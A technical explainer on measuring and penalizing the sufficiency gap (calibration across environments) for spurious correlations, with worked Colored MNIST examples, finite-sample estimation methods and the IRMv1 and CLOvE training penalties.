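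Comparing losses across environments and comparing outcome rates can lead to opposite conclusions about a model. Suppose one hospital's images are so blurred that every patient gets a score of 0.5, and half of them are ill. Another hospital's images are clear, and every score is 0 or 1 and correct. The average squared loss is 0.25 in the first hospital and 0 in the second, so the model fails a test of equal loss. But it is calibrated in both hospitals, so its sufficiency gap is zero. A difference in loss may reflect how hard the cases are, whereas the sufficiency gap compares only the outcome rates at a given score.

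### The pairwise form and how to convert it

To measure how far a score is from satisfying the constraint, Creager and colleagues use the pairwise form of the gap:

Δ = E[ |E[Y | f(X), e₁] − E[Y | f(X), e₂]| ]

They credit the measure to Liu and colleagues, who defined the pooled form.

Two misprints in the paper could confuse a reader who checks the arithmetic. The 2021 version omits the absolute value from the definition, although the 2020 version includes it. In both versions, the calculation for a color classifier on Colored MNIST subtracts the difference for red images from the difference for green images instead of adding them. The stated result of 1/10 is correct, but the printed line gives 0. Omitting the absolute value would also give 0, because red images are positive less often in the environment where color is 80% reliable, and green images are positive more often there. The signed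 differences cancel, so a model that uses only color appears to have no gap.

Converting between the two forms takes three steps. Among cases with a given score, p is the share from environment 1, and r₁ and r₂ are the outcome rates in environments 1 and 2.

1. The combined rate is r = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂.
2. The distance from r₁ to r is (1 − p)·|r₁ − r₂|, and the distance from r₂ to r is p·|r₁ − r₂|.
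3. A share p of the cases has the distance for environment 1 and a share 1 − p has the distance for environment 2, so the average distance is p(1 − p)·|r₁ − r₂| + (1 − p)p·|r₁ − r₂| = 2p(1 − p)·|r₁ − r₂|.

The pooled form is therefore 2p(1 − p) times the pairwise difference at each score. The factor is 0.5 when the environments contribute equally, 0.42 when one contributes 30% of the cases, 0.18 at 10% and about 0.02 at 1%. This is why the 10-point difference for a small group in the previous section gave an overall gap of only 0.018. If p varies from score to score, as it does when one hospital has sicker patients, an analyst has to convert at each score before averaging.

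If a score occurs in only one environment, the factor is zero and the pooled form counts those cases as having no gap. The pairwise difference is undefined there because one of its two rates is missing. Wald and colleagues' definition of an invariant classifier avoids this problem by requiring equal outcome rates only at scores that occur in both environments.

The pairwise form is usually easier to interpret when checking for a spurious feature, because an unstable link can show up in a small hospital as well as in a large one, if the small hospital has enough patients to estimate the rates. The pooled form is more convenient with many environments, since ten hospitals make 45 pairs but only one pooled gap.

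### Three classifiers on Colored MNIST

The gap on Colored MNIST can be calculated exactly, without training anything. The calculation assumes that the two training environments are the same size and have equal numbers of positive and negative labels.

A classifier that uses only color scores every red image 0.85 and every green image 0.15. Red images are positive 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while green images are positive 20% and 10% of the time. The rates differ between environments by 0.10 at both scores, so the pairwise gap is 0.10 and the pooled gap is 0.05.

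A classifier that uses only shape gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25. These are the actual outcome rates in both environments, so both forms of the gap are zero.

The best predictor that uses both clues gives a separate score to each combination of color and shape. The outcome rate for each combination comes from multiplying the odds from color by the odds from shape. For a red image of a low digit, shape gives odds of 3 to 1 against, while color gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor in one environment and 9 to 1 in the other. The combined odds are 4 to 3 and 9 to 3, so the outcome rates are 57.1% and 75%.

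| Image | Score | Positive, 80% environment | Positive, 90% environment | Difference | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, digit 5 to 9 | 0.94 | 92.3% | 96.4% | 0.041 | 33.75% |
| Red, digit 0 to 4 | 0.65 | 57.1% | 75.0% | 0.179 | 16.25% |
| Green, digit 5 to 9 | 0.35 | 42.9% | 25.0% | 0.179 | 16.25% |
| Green, digit 0 to 4 | 0.06 | 7.7% | 3.6% | 0.041 | 33.75% |

The pairwise gap is 0.675 × 0.041 + 0.325 × 0.179, or about 0.086, and the pooled gap is about 0.043. Adding shape lowers the gap because two clues that agree determine the outcome in most cases in both environments, so the outcome rates can differ only a little.

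This predictor has a lower gap but makes the same decision as the color-only classifier for every image, because it scores both red combinations above 0.5 and both green ones below it. It therefore fails in the same way at test.

A model that makes far better decisions can have the same gap. Suppose a model scores the four combinations 0.9 (red, high digit), 0.6 (green, high digit), 0.4 (red, low digit) and 0.1 (green, low digit). It decides by shape alone and uses color only to raise or lower the score. The sufficiency gap depends on which images share a score, not on the scores' values. This model divides the images into the same four sets as the best predictor, so it has the same gap.

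| Classifier | Pairwise gap | Pooled gap | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 0.100 | 0.050 | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Best use of both | 0.086 | 0.043 | 85% | 10% |
| Shape decides, color adjusts | 0.086 | 0.043 | 75% | 75% |

The size of the gap depends partly on how much the training environments happen to differ, so it does not measure how much harm a spurious feature will do. If color had been 84% reliable in one training environment and 86% in the other, the color-only classifier would have had a pairwise gap of 0.02 and still only 10% accuracy at test.

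Trained networks come close to these idealized figures. Creager and colleagues report test accuracy of 10.1% for a classifier hard-coded to use color and 72.6% for a network that saw the images without color. A network trained in the ordinary way on the colored images scored 13.8%.

### Why ordinary training leaves a gap here

The previous section reported that ordinary training tends to bring the sufficiency gap close to zero, which may seem to contradict this example. Liu and colleagues' excess-risk theorem covers neural networks, because it needs the loss to be convex (curving upward) in the prediction, not in the network's weights. Creager and colleagues write that Liu and colleagues' results do not hold for neural networks because those results assume a convex loss, but this objection is mistaken in the case of the excess-risk theorem.

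The gap in Colored MNIST comes from missing group information. The best score based on the image has a squared loss about 0.0029 above that of a benchmark that also knows the environment, because the label probabilities for a red 3 differ between environments and the image doesn't reveal which one it came from. The square root of this excess loss, about 0.053, is an upper limit on the gap, and the pooled gap of 0.043 is within it.

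More data does not remove this kind of gap, so a developer can help diagnose a gap by checking whether it shrinks as the training set grows. If it shrinks steadily, the model was probably just undertrained. A gap that levels off above zero suggests that the link between features and label differs between environments, or that the type of model is too limited to capture the link. Neither explanation identifies which feature is responsible.

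### Invariance and calibration in every environment

Wald and colleagues approached the same condition through calibration, which is practical because standard tools can already measure it. They say a representation contains a spurious correlation if the label still depends on the environment once the representation is known, and they treat the score as the representation.

Their first result is a lemma that connects the two ideas:

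- If a score is invariant across the training environments, some relabeling of its values makes it calibrated in all of them, without increasing its mean squared error in any.
- If a score is calibrated in every training environment, it is invariant across them.

This is the relation between sufficiency and calibration from the previous section, plus a claim about error. The relabeling replaces each score with the outcome rate among the cases that share it, which is the single number that gives those cases the lowest mean squared error. In the earlier example, scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 had outcome rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so relabeling lowers the mean squared error at those scores by 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 in both groups.

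Calibration in the training environments carries over to any mixture of them. If the outcome rate at a score of 0.9 is 90% in each of two hospitals, it is also 90% in a third hospital whose patients resemble a mixture of the first two. But a new environment may not be such a mixture. For example, if color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another, no mixture of the two has 10% agreement. Wald and colleagues had to make assumptions about how the data are generated to draw any conclusions about such cases.

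The analysis assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the environment does not affect the label directly. The environment may change how common the label's causes are and how some of the label's effects appear. If it could act on the label directly, the risk for a patient with given features could differ arbitrarily in a new hospital, and nothing learned in the old hospitals would limit the difference.

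### How many environments a linear model needs

With these assumptions and a simple enough model, passing the test in enough environments proves that the model ignores spurious features. Wald and colleagues' first theorem covers a yes-or-no label with the same base rate in every environment. Within each class, each feature follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The stable features have the same distributions across environments, while the averages and variances of the spurious ones change. The linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a total t, and converts t to a score.

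Suppose there are d spurious features. If such a model is calibrated in more than 2d training environments, and those environments differ from one another in a sufficiently varied way, its weights on the spurious features are all zero. Exceptions have probability zero if the parameters of the environments are drawn at random from a continuous range.

The proof works by showing that each environment adds an equation. In environment i, let Dᵢ be the difference between the average total for positives and for negatives, and let Vᵢ be the variance of the total among cases with the same label. Wald's setup places the two averages symmetrically around zero. The log-odds that a case with total t is positive are then

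log-odds of the base rate + (Dᵢ / Vᵢ) × t

The base rate is the same everywhere, so a total has the same meaning in two environments only if Dᵢ / Vᵢ is the same in both. This is always true for a model that puts no weight on spurious features, because neither D nor V changes. If the model does use them, it is true only when D and V change by the same factor.

That can happen by coincidence when there are few environments. Suppose a model adds two features with equal weights. One is stable, with a difference of 1 between positives and negatives and a variance of 1, and the other is spurious.

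| Environment | Spurious feature: difference | Spurious feature: variance | D / V for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | (1 + 2) / (1 + 1) = 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 1/3 | (1 + 1) / (1 + 1/3) = 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 1) = 0.75 |

The spurious feature separates positives from negatives less in B than in A, but it is also less noisy, and the two changes offset each other. The model therefore passes the test in these two environments, although half of its total comes from the spurious feature. It fails in environment C. With a weight of 1 on the stable feature, the only other nonzero weight on the spurious feature that passes in A and B is −3, which also fails in C. The theorem requires more than two environments for one spurious feature, and here three are enough.

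More spurious features mean more weights that could balance the equations, so more environments are needed to rule them all out. If the spurious features are independent of each other among cases with the same label, and all have the same variance within each environment, d + 2 environments are enough. For the general case, Wald and colleagues prove that more than 2d environments are enough, though counting equations and unknowns suggests that fewer would also be enough.

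Their second theorem covers models that predict a quantity instead of a yes-or-no label. The features that cause the outcome may be distributed differently in each environment, as when one hospital has more smokers, but their effect on the outcome stays the same. The model is again linear and the features are Gaussian. With c causal features and d spurious ones, the theorem requires more than max(c + 2, d) environments and mild conditions on how they vary. A model calibrated in all these environments must give zero weight to the spurious features and the true weight to each causal feature.

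Here calibration means that the line relating predictions to average outcomes has the same slope and intercept in every environment. Cleary applied a similar standard to college tests in 1966, comparing racial groups instead of hospitals.

These requirements are hard to meet in practice. Under the first theorem, a model with 100 spurious features needs 201 environments. One real dataset that Wald and colleagues later use to test their methods has tissue images from four training hospitals, enough to rule out reliance on one spurious feature but not on two. The proofs also assume unlimited data from each environment and a linear model, which a deep network is not. The paper presents the theorems as motivation for using calibration across environments, not as a full justification.

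### Testing a representation instead of a score

The environment invariance constraint applies to a whole representation, while the sufficiency gap usually applies to a score. A score is typically a weighted sum of the representation's features, passed through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1. Cases with different representations can therefore get the same score, which can change the result of the test.

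In the example with environments A and B, a representation made of both features fails the test, but one made of their sum passes. The log-odds of a positive label are the stable feature plus 2 times the spurious feature in A, and the stable feature plus 3 times the spurious feature in B. Cases with the same pair of values therefore have different risks in A and B. The sum passes because it mixes cases whose risk is higher in B with cases whose risk is lower in B, and these differences cancel.

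Conversely, a representation may satisfy the constraint while a score based on it does not, if the score gives the same value to cases with different risks and the mix of those cases varies between environments. This can't happen with the best score for that representation, E[Y | Φ(X)]. If the constraint holds, all cases with a best score of 0.7 have a 70% risk in every environment, whatever their mix.

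The two tests also measure different things. Testing the representation shows whether the information available for the final prediction includes something unstable, while testing the score comes closer to showing whether the prediction uses it. A network might represent color in its last layer but give it no weight, so the representation could fail while the score passes. The score is usually more relevant when deciding whether to deploy a model. The representation matters more to someone who plans to train a new final layer on it, because the new layer may pick up the color.

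Neither test works well on a model that receives the environment as an input. Liu and colleagues prove that for any representation, however spurious, the score E[Y | Φ(X), A] is sufficient and calibrated. A color classifier that receives the environment could score red images 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other and have no gap. The color representation alone would still have its pairwise gap of 0.10, but adding the environment to the representation would hide that gap too, because no value of the representation would then occur in two environments.

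Testing a representation requires much more data than testing a single score. An analyst can sort scores into ten bins and compare outcome rates across environments in each bin. Ten bins for each of five features would make 100,000 cells, most of them empty in at least one environment. Invariant risk minimization avoids binning by checking whether the same final layer is optimal in every environment.

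A more recent approach tests sets of directions in feature space. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) defines an "invariance gap" for a subspace, which is zero if the features in that subspace relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The number of dimensions is fixed in advance, because keeping no features would trivially give a gap of zero. The gap identifies the stable features if and only if their subspace is the only one of that size with a gap of zero. In the case the paper analyzes, environments differ only in how far the label shifts the spurious features. If that shift is the same in every training environment, no amount of data can separate the spurious features from the stable ones.

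## Estimating the gap from a finite sample

An analyst can calculate the exact gaps on Colored MNIST because the dataset was built with known probabilities. With hospital data, the analyst has to estimate each outcome rate from a limited number of patients, and errors in those estimates usually make the gap look larger than it is.

### The bin estimator

Liu and colleagues estimate the pooled gap in four steps:

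1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten intervals of equal width, and sort the test cases into these bins by score.
2. In each bin, calculate the share of positives among all cases.
3. In each bin, calculate the same share for each group separately.
4. For every test case, take the absolute difference between its group's rate and the combined rate in its bin, and average these differences over all cases.

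Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 60 patients from one hospital, of whom 51 are ill (85%), and 40 from another, of whom 38 are ill (95%). The combined rate is 89%. The first hospital's rate differs from it by 0.04 and the second's by 0.06, so the average difference for this bin, weighted by number of patients, is 0.048.

Equal-width bins can contain too few people to estimate a rate. This happened with some bins in the Broward data, which has about a sixth as many cases as Adult, so Liu and colleagues used eight quantile bins there, each with the same number of people. With ten bins on Adult, every bin had enough cases. They note that the estimate changes with the number of bins, and they left the effects of other choices to future work.

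Quantile bins can give false results when many cases have the same score. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, traced a false result to a sorting routine that kept tied scores in the order of the data file. If the file lists all positives before all negatives, a model that gives every case the same score ends up with bins that are entirely positive or entirely negative. When half the cases are positive, a constant score of 0.5 is calibrated, but its measured calibration error is about 0.5. After Biswas corrected the routine, the seemingly significant calibration differences between demographic groups disappeared. In a sufficiency test, a file sorted by hospital would cause the opposite error and hide a gap, because patients with the same score would land in different bins and the analyst would never compare them. Keeping tied scores in one bin prevents both errors.

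### Why chance inflates the gap

Suppose two hospitals have the same true outcome rate r in a bin. Their observed rates will still differ by chance, and taking the absolute value makes every such difference count as a gap. If the hospitals have n₁ and n₂ cases in the bin, the expected absolute difference is about

√(2/π) × √( r(1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The second square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the observed rates. Multiplying it by √(2/π), about 0.8, gives the average absolute difference.

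If a model has no true gap, the outcome rate is 0.5, and there are 50 cases from each hospital, the difference between two hospitals' observed outcome rates has a standard deviation of 0.10 and an expected absolute value of 0.08. The color classifier on Colored MNIST has a pairwise gap of 0.10, so at this sample size a model with no true gap would, on average, show a gap almost as large.

| Cases per group in the bin | Expected difference when the true gap is zero |
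|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.04 |
| 800 | 0.02 |

These figures are for an outcome rate of 50%. At a rate of 10%, they are about 40% lower. For the pooled form with groups of equal size, they are half as large.

Averaging over many bins doesn't remove the bias, because no bin can contribute a negative amount. Doubling the number of bins halves the cases in each and raises the bias by about 41%. Adding cases from only one hospital doesn't reduce the bias much. With 50 cases from one hospital and 1,000 from the other, the expected difference is still 0.058.

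This bias could account for most of the gender sufficiency gap of about 0.03 that Liu and colleagues found on the Broward data. Each of the eight bins holds about 180 test cases. If half reoffend, chance alone produces a pooled gap of about 0.03 when men and women are equally common, and 0.024 when a fifth are women. This sampling noise is separate from the 1/√n limit on how fast training can reduce the true gap.

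### Correcting the bias

Subtracting the expected chance difference from the estimate overcorrects when the gap is real. If the true difference is 0.10 and each hospital has 50 cases, the expected estimate is about 0.12, and subtracting the expected chance difference of 0.08 would leave only 0.04.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) deals with the same problem in calibration error, and describes its correction for absolute differences as a heuristic. Squared differences are easier to correct. For two hospitals with observed rates r₁ and r₂, an unbiased estimate of the squared difference is

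(r₁ − r₂)² − r₁(1 − r₁)/(n₁ − 1) − r₂(1 − r₂)/(n₂ − 1)

If the observed rates are 45% and 55% with 50 cases each, the squared difference is 0.01 and the correction is also about 0.01, so the corrected estimate is about zero. Some bins will have negative corrected values, and the analyst has to keep them in the average because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back. In simulations of perfectly calibrated models, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that a corrected estimator with quantile bins had the least bias among the methods that also worked in realistic conditions.

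Another solution is to split the data. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error by fitting a correction to the scores on one part of the data and measuring how much the correction helps on another. A poor fit can only lower the expected estimate. For absolute error, the fit only needs to identify correctly whether the true rate is above or below the score.

The same idea works for two hospitals. The analyst uses half the data to decide which hospital has the higher rate in each bin, then measures the difference in that direction on the other half, counting it as negative if the order reverses. If the true gap is zero, the expected estimate is zero, but the method tends to underestimate real gaps. For example, if the true difference is 0.10 and each half has 50 cases per hospital in the bin, the chosen direction is right about 84% of the time and the expected estimate is 0.068.

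### A permutation test

A permutation test shows how large a gap chance would produce in a given dataset. The analyst keeps every score and label fixed, shuffles the hospital names among the cases within each bin, and recalculates the gap. The average gap over a thousand shuffles is the baseline for a model with no true gap. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original one, whose gap is at least as large as the observed gap.

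Shuffling within a bin treats all its cases as if they had the same score. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, calculate how much harm this can do. For two groups and a yes-or-no label, the rate of false alarms exceeds its intended level by at most

4 × the sum over bins of (m − 1) × G × R

Here m is the number of cases in a bin, G is the largest difference in the mix of groups between any two scores in the bin, and R is the largest difference in outcome rate between them. Because G and R multiply, wide bins cause false alarms only when both the mix of groups and the outcome rate change within a bin.

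### When bins are too wide

Suppose a score is calibrated in two hospitals. In the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, one hospital's patients have an average score of 0.82 and the other's have an average of 0.88. Their illness rates will be 0.82 and 0.88, so the bin will show a gap of 0.06 even though there is no gap at any score. More data will not remove this difference, and it may be significant under the permutation test.

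Wide bins can also hide a real gap. If one hospital has the higher illness rate for scores from 0.80 to 0.85 and the lower rate from 0.85 to 0.90, the two differences can cancel in a bin from 0.80 to 0.90.

Narrower bins reduce both errors but increase the noise. Chen and colleagues show that for statistics that sum a contribution from each bin, such as the gap, the test remains valid in large samples if the number of equal-width bins grows faster than n^0.4, where n is the sample size. The result assumes that the group mix and the outcome rate change smoothly with the score. Using ten bins for every sample size does not meet the growth condition.

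They also analyze the narrowest useful bins, which are pairs of cases with neighboring scores. Suppose 100 cases have evenly spaced scores between 0.8 and 0.9, and one hospital's share rises from 30% to 70% over that range. For a single bin and a calibrated score, the formula gives 4 × 99 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 16, which is no guarantee. For 50 pairs, it gives about 0.0008.

The absolute gap doesn't work with pairs, because swapping two patients' hospitals doesn't change the size of the difference between their labels. The analyst instead takes pairs of patients from different hospitals in which only one is ill, and counts how often the ill patient comes from the hospital expected to have the higher rate of illness. Without a gap, this should happen about half the time. The expected direction may have to vary with the score. On Colored MNIST, the differences for red and green images have opposite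 signs, so counting in the same direction for every score would miss the color classifier's gap.

### Methods without bins

*A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations* (Tygert, 2021) avoids choosing bins by adding up differences between the groups in order of score. The method sorts the cases from both groups together by score, averages the outcomes over each run of consecutive cases from one group, and compares each average with those of the neighboring runs. A graph of the running total of these differences slopes up or down wherever the groups' outcome rates differ. The Kuiper statistic is the vertical distance between the graph's highest and lowest points.

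Without a gap, the running total fluctuates randomly on a scale of at most about 1/√n, where n is the number of differences. In one simulation without a gap, the Kuiper statistic was 1.1 times this scale. It was 7.8 times the scale in a second simulation, where the groups' outcome rates differed and the group with the higher rate became the one with the lower rate over a short range of scores near 0.9. A calibration plot with ten bins smoothed over this reversal, and one with 50 bins was too noisy at low scores.

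The method requires distinct scores, so the analyst has to add tiny random amounts to tied ones. Tygert recommends comparing a group with the full population instead wherever possible, using the method from *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2020). That comparison corresponds to the pooled form of the gap.

The Kuiper statistic can be smaller than the gap because differences in opposite directions offset each other in the running total. For the color classifier, the total falls to −0.05 over the green images and returns to zero over the red ones. The statistic is therefore 0.05, while the pairwise gap is 0.10.

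*Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) uses kernel regression, which estimates the outcome rate at a score by averaging nearby cases and giving the closest ones the most weight. It compares the groups' curves at a set of chosen scores, adjusts the p-values for the number of comparisons, and allows for several records from the same person. The analyst has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, which involves the same trade-off as choosing a bin width. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) draws a confidence band around each of two curves and identifies the regions where the bands do not overlap.

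### Testing representations

Binning is impractical for a representation with many features, so the analyst needs a conditional independence test, which checks whether the label still depends on the group once the representation is known. Shah and Peters (2020) proved that if such a test keeps its false-alarm rate within the chosen limit for every continuous distribution, it cannot detect any dependence better than chance. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an extreme example, in which two variables both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two look directly related unless the analyst knows to check that digit.

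He et al. study a common kernel test that predicts each of two variables from a third and checks whether the prediction errors are related. For a representation, the test would predict the label and the group from the features. If both predictions are imperfect in the same region, their errors can be related even when the label and group are unrelated given the features. In two simulated settings, the test raised false alarms 10% and 21% of the time, compared with the usual target of 5%. Fitting the predictions on separate data does not solve this by itself. If the predictions do not improve as the test set grows, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

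Conditional mutual information measures the size of the dependence. It equals the drop in logistic loss when the best possible predictor receives the group as well as the representation. An analyst can approximate it by training one model with the group and one without, then comparing their losses on held-out data. Both models must be close to the best possible. If the model without the group is poorly trained, the group will look more informative than it is. The true drop can be small even for a spurious feature. For a representation that contains only color on Colored MNIST, it is 0.014 bits per image, about 2% of the loss.

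### Small groups

Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, show how a small group can mislead an audit. They trained a network to detect malignant skin lesions on data with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. By several common measures, the network appeared less well calibrated for dark skin. When they reduced the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one, the differences disappeared. A smaller test set also makes real differences harder to detect, so they repeated the comparison on simulated data with known probabilities. The simulations confirmed that the measures rise as the sample shrinks, especially for well-calibrated models.

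Recent papers differ on how much weight to give small groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports the error within the worst group, so that its overall measure does not hide a small group's errors. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) divide each group's error by the noise expected for its size before looking for the worst group, because their results were mostly noise without this step. They suggest at least ten or so cases per group, but this is far too few within a single bin, where chance alone would produce a difference of 0.18 between groups of ten. Reporting each group's gap next to the gap expected by chance keeps small groups' errors visible while showing how large a gap noise could produce.

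A test may find no gap in a small group only because there is too little data. With 50 cases per group in one bin and outcome rates near 50%, a standard test at the 5% level needs a true difference of about 28 percentage points to detect it four times out of five. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, examined differences in error rates on synthetic patient data split in 15 ways, such as by income or insurance. Across these splits, the number of significant results had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the difference, and 0.78 with the difference divided by the smallest one the test could detect.

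Estimating a separate correction for each small group can increase the differences between groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026) studies prediction sets, which are lists of answers meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. The share that do is called coverage. Some of the paper's 12 demographic groups had fewer than 50 cases for setting a threshold. Separate thresholds widened the gap in coverage between the best and worst groups from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points. Pulling each threshold toward the overall one, most strongly for the smallest groups, reduced the gap to 13.3 points.

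### A procedure for measuring the gap

1. **Use held-out data.** A large network can fit its training labels so closely that the gap on the training data almost vanishes. If patients have several images each, keep all of a patient's images on the same side of every split, and use one image per patient for the permutation test.
2. **Set a minimum count.** Choose it from the size of gap that matters. At an outcome rate of 50%, reducing the chance difference in a bin to 0.02 takes about 800 cases from each group.
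3. **Find the shared score range.** Compare groups only in bins where each meets the minimum, and report what share of all cases those bins contain. In a lending example from DiCiccio and colleagues, all men score below 0.5 and all women score 0.5 or higher, so there is no shared range to test.
4. **Calculate a baseline.** Shuffle the groups within bins, and report the average shuffled gap and the p-value alongside the observed gap. Repeat this with narrower bins, since a gap caused by wide bins should shrink toward the baseline.
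5. **Give an interval.** Resample patients rather than images, and use the split-data estimate. An interval made from resampled values of the ordinary estimate will almost never include zero, even when the true gap is zero, because chance makes nearly every resampled gap positive.

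## Training and choosing models by calibration across environments

A developer who finds a sufficiency gap between two hospitals can either train many models and keep one for which a given score corresponds to the same average outcome at both, or penalize the gap during training. Penalizing the gap takes more work because the penalty must change smoothly with the model's parameters.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training software calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The bin estimator of the gap can't provide this direction, because a slight change in the weights usually leaves every case in the same bin, so the outcome rates and the gap don't change. Occasionally a case crosses into another bin and the gap jumps. Each step also typically uses at most a few hundred cases,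 too few to fill ten bins for every hospital.

### The IRMv1 penalty

Invariant risk minimization looks for a representation on which the same final layer is optimal in every environment. For squared and logistic loss, the best final layer gives each value of the representation its outcome rate. One layer can therefore be best everywhere only if the outcome rates agree, which is the environment invariance constraint. Checking this directly would mean fitting a new best layer for every environment after each training step. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the check with a penalty, IRMv1, in three moves:

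1. **Use a linear final layer and measure how far it is from optimal.** The distance between its weights and an environment's best weights is a poor measure. If the representation contains a spurious feature multiplied by a small number c, the best weight on that feature grows as c shrinks, so the distance stays large until c is exactly zero. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is smoother, and it is zero when the layer is optimal.
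2. **Fix the final layer.** Doubling the representation and halving the weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Without a fixed layer, training could shrink the penalty by rescaling the representation.
3. **Make the fixed layer the number 1.** They prove that a single number is enough for linear predictors. The representation is then the model's output itself.

Training minimizes the sum over environments of

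Rₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × f) at w = 1)²

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment.

With squared loss, the slope is twice the average of f(X) × (f(X) − Y). If rₑ(s) is the outcome rate at score s in environment e, this equals twice the average of s × (s − rₑ(s)). In the example where every patient has a score of 0.9 and the illness rates are 85% and 95%, the slope is 0.09 in one hospital and −0.09 in the other. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, but the penalty squares each hospital's slope before adding them.

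The penalty therefore depends on one weighted average of the calibration errors within each environment. For squared loss the weights are the scores, and for logistic loss they are the scores' log-odds. Calibration requires the error to be zero at every score, but a model can satisfy IRMv1 if its weighted errors at different scores cancel.

### A penalty of zero with a spurious feature

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a simple problem in which this happens. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for color. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Color agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% at test. They coded the labels as −1 and 1, so scaling an output moves the score toward or away from 0.5. Each calibration error is therefore weighted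 by the score's distance from 0.5.

Among the predictors with no penalty, the one with the lowest training loss uses color. Its scores for high digits, converted to the range from 0 to 1, are shown below. The scores for low digits mirror these.

| | Red, digit 5 to 9 | Green, digit 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.978 | 0.647 |
| Outcome rate, 80% environment | 0.973 | 0.692 |
| Outcome rate, 75% environment | 0.964 | 0.750 |
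| Outcome rate, test environment | 0.500 | 0.988 |

In the 80% environment, color and shape agree on 74% of images. The weighted errors are 0.74 × 0.478 × (−0.005) for those images and 0.26 × 0.147 × 0.045 for the rest. These come to about −0.0017 and 0.0017, so they cancel. The errors in the 75% environment are larger, but they cancel too.

They cancel even in the test environment, where only half the images with a score of 0.978 are positive. For a fixed predictor, the slope is a linear function of color's reliability, so if it is zero at two levels of reliability, it is zero at all of them. Adding training environments therefore does not help. Training produces the same predictor for any number of environments, as long as color is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

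| Predictor | Score, red high digit | Score, green high digit | Squared loss in training | Squared loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.969 | 0.723 | 0.078 | 0.152 |
| IRMv1 | 0.978 | 0.647 | 0.080 | 0.191 |
| Shape only | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

A stronger penalty makes the predictor rely more on color, and its test loss ends up higher than with ordinary training. (The losses in the paper are twice as large because of its coding. The paper reports a test loss of 0.28 for ordinary training, but the loss computed from its own predictor is 0.30.) All three predictors decide by shape, so their accuracy is 90% in every environment, and only their probabilities get worse. The penalty also leaves the pairwise sufficiency gap unchanged at about 0.022, because ordinary training and IRMv1 divide the images into the same four sets.

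Requiring calibration in both environments rules out both of these predictors. The average label for red high digits is 0.973 in one environment and 0.964 in the other, so no single score can match both. Kamath and colleagues calculated the average label for all 15 ways of selecting one or more of the four combinations of shape and color, and only five of these averages do not depend on how reliable color is. Those five averages allow two calibrated predictors, one that uses only shape and one that gives every image a score of 0.5. The shape predictor has the lower loss, so a method that minimizes loss subject to calibration would find it.

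IRMv1 finds the shape predictor on the original Colored MNIST, where shape is wrong 25% of the time. In the two-bit problem, it fails to find that predictor when shape is wrong less than about 15% of the time.

### CLOvE

Wald and colleagues built a penalty that covers every score. If a model is calibrated, the error Y − f(X) averages to zero at each score. The average of g(f(X)) × (Y − f(X)) is then zero for any function g. IRMv1 with squared loss tests only the function g(s) = s. A kernel makes it possible to test a very large set of functions at once. It is a formula k(s, s′) for how similar two scores are, typically close to 1 for nearby scores and close to 0 for distant ones. The largest average that any function in the set can produce, squared, is the average over all pairs of cases i and j of

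(Yᵢ − sᵢ) × (Yⱼ − sⱼ) × k(sᵢ, sⱼ)

This formula uses no bins and changes smoothly with the scores. Suppose two cases each have a score of 0.7. If both are positive, the product of their errors is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If both are negative, it is 0.49, and if they differ, it is −0.21. When 70% of such cases are positive, the average over independent pairs is zero. When 60% are positive, the average is 0.01, the square of the calibration error. Using s × s′ as the kernel gives the IRMv1 penalty for squared loss, up to a constant factor.

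CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments) calculates a penalty of this kind for each environment and adds up the penalties. Training minimizes the ordinary loss, which rewards accuracy, plus λ times their sum.

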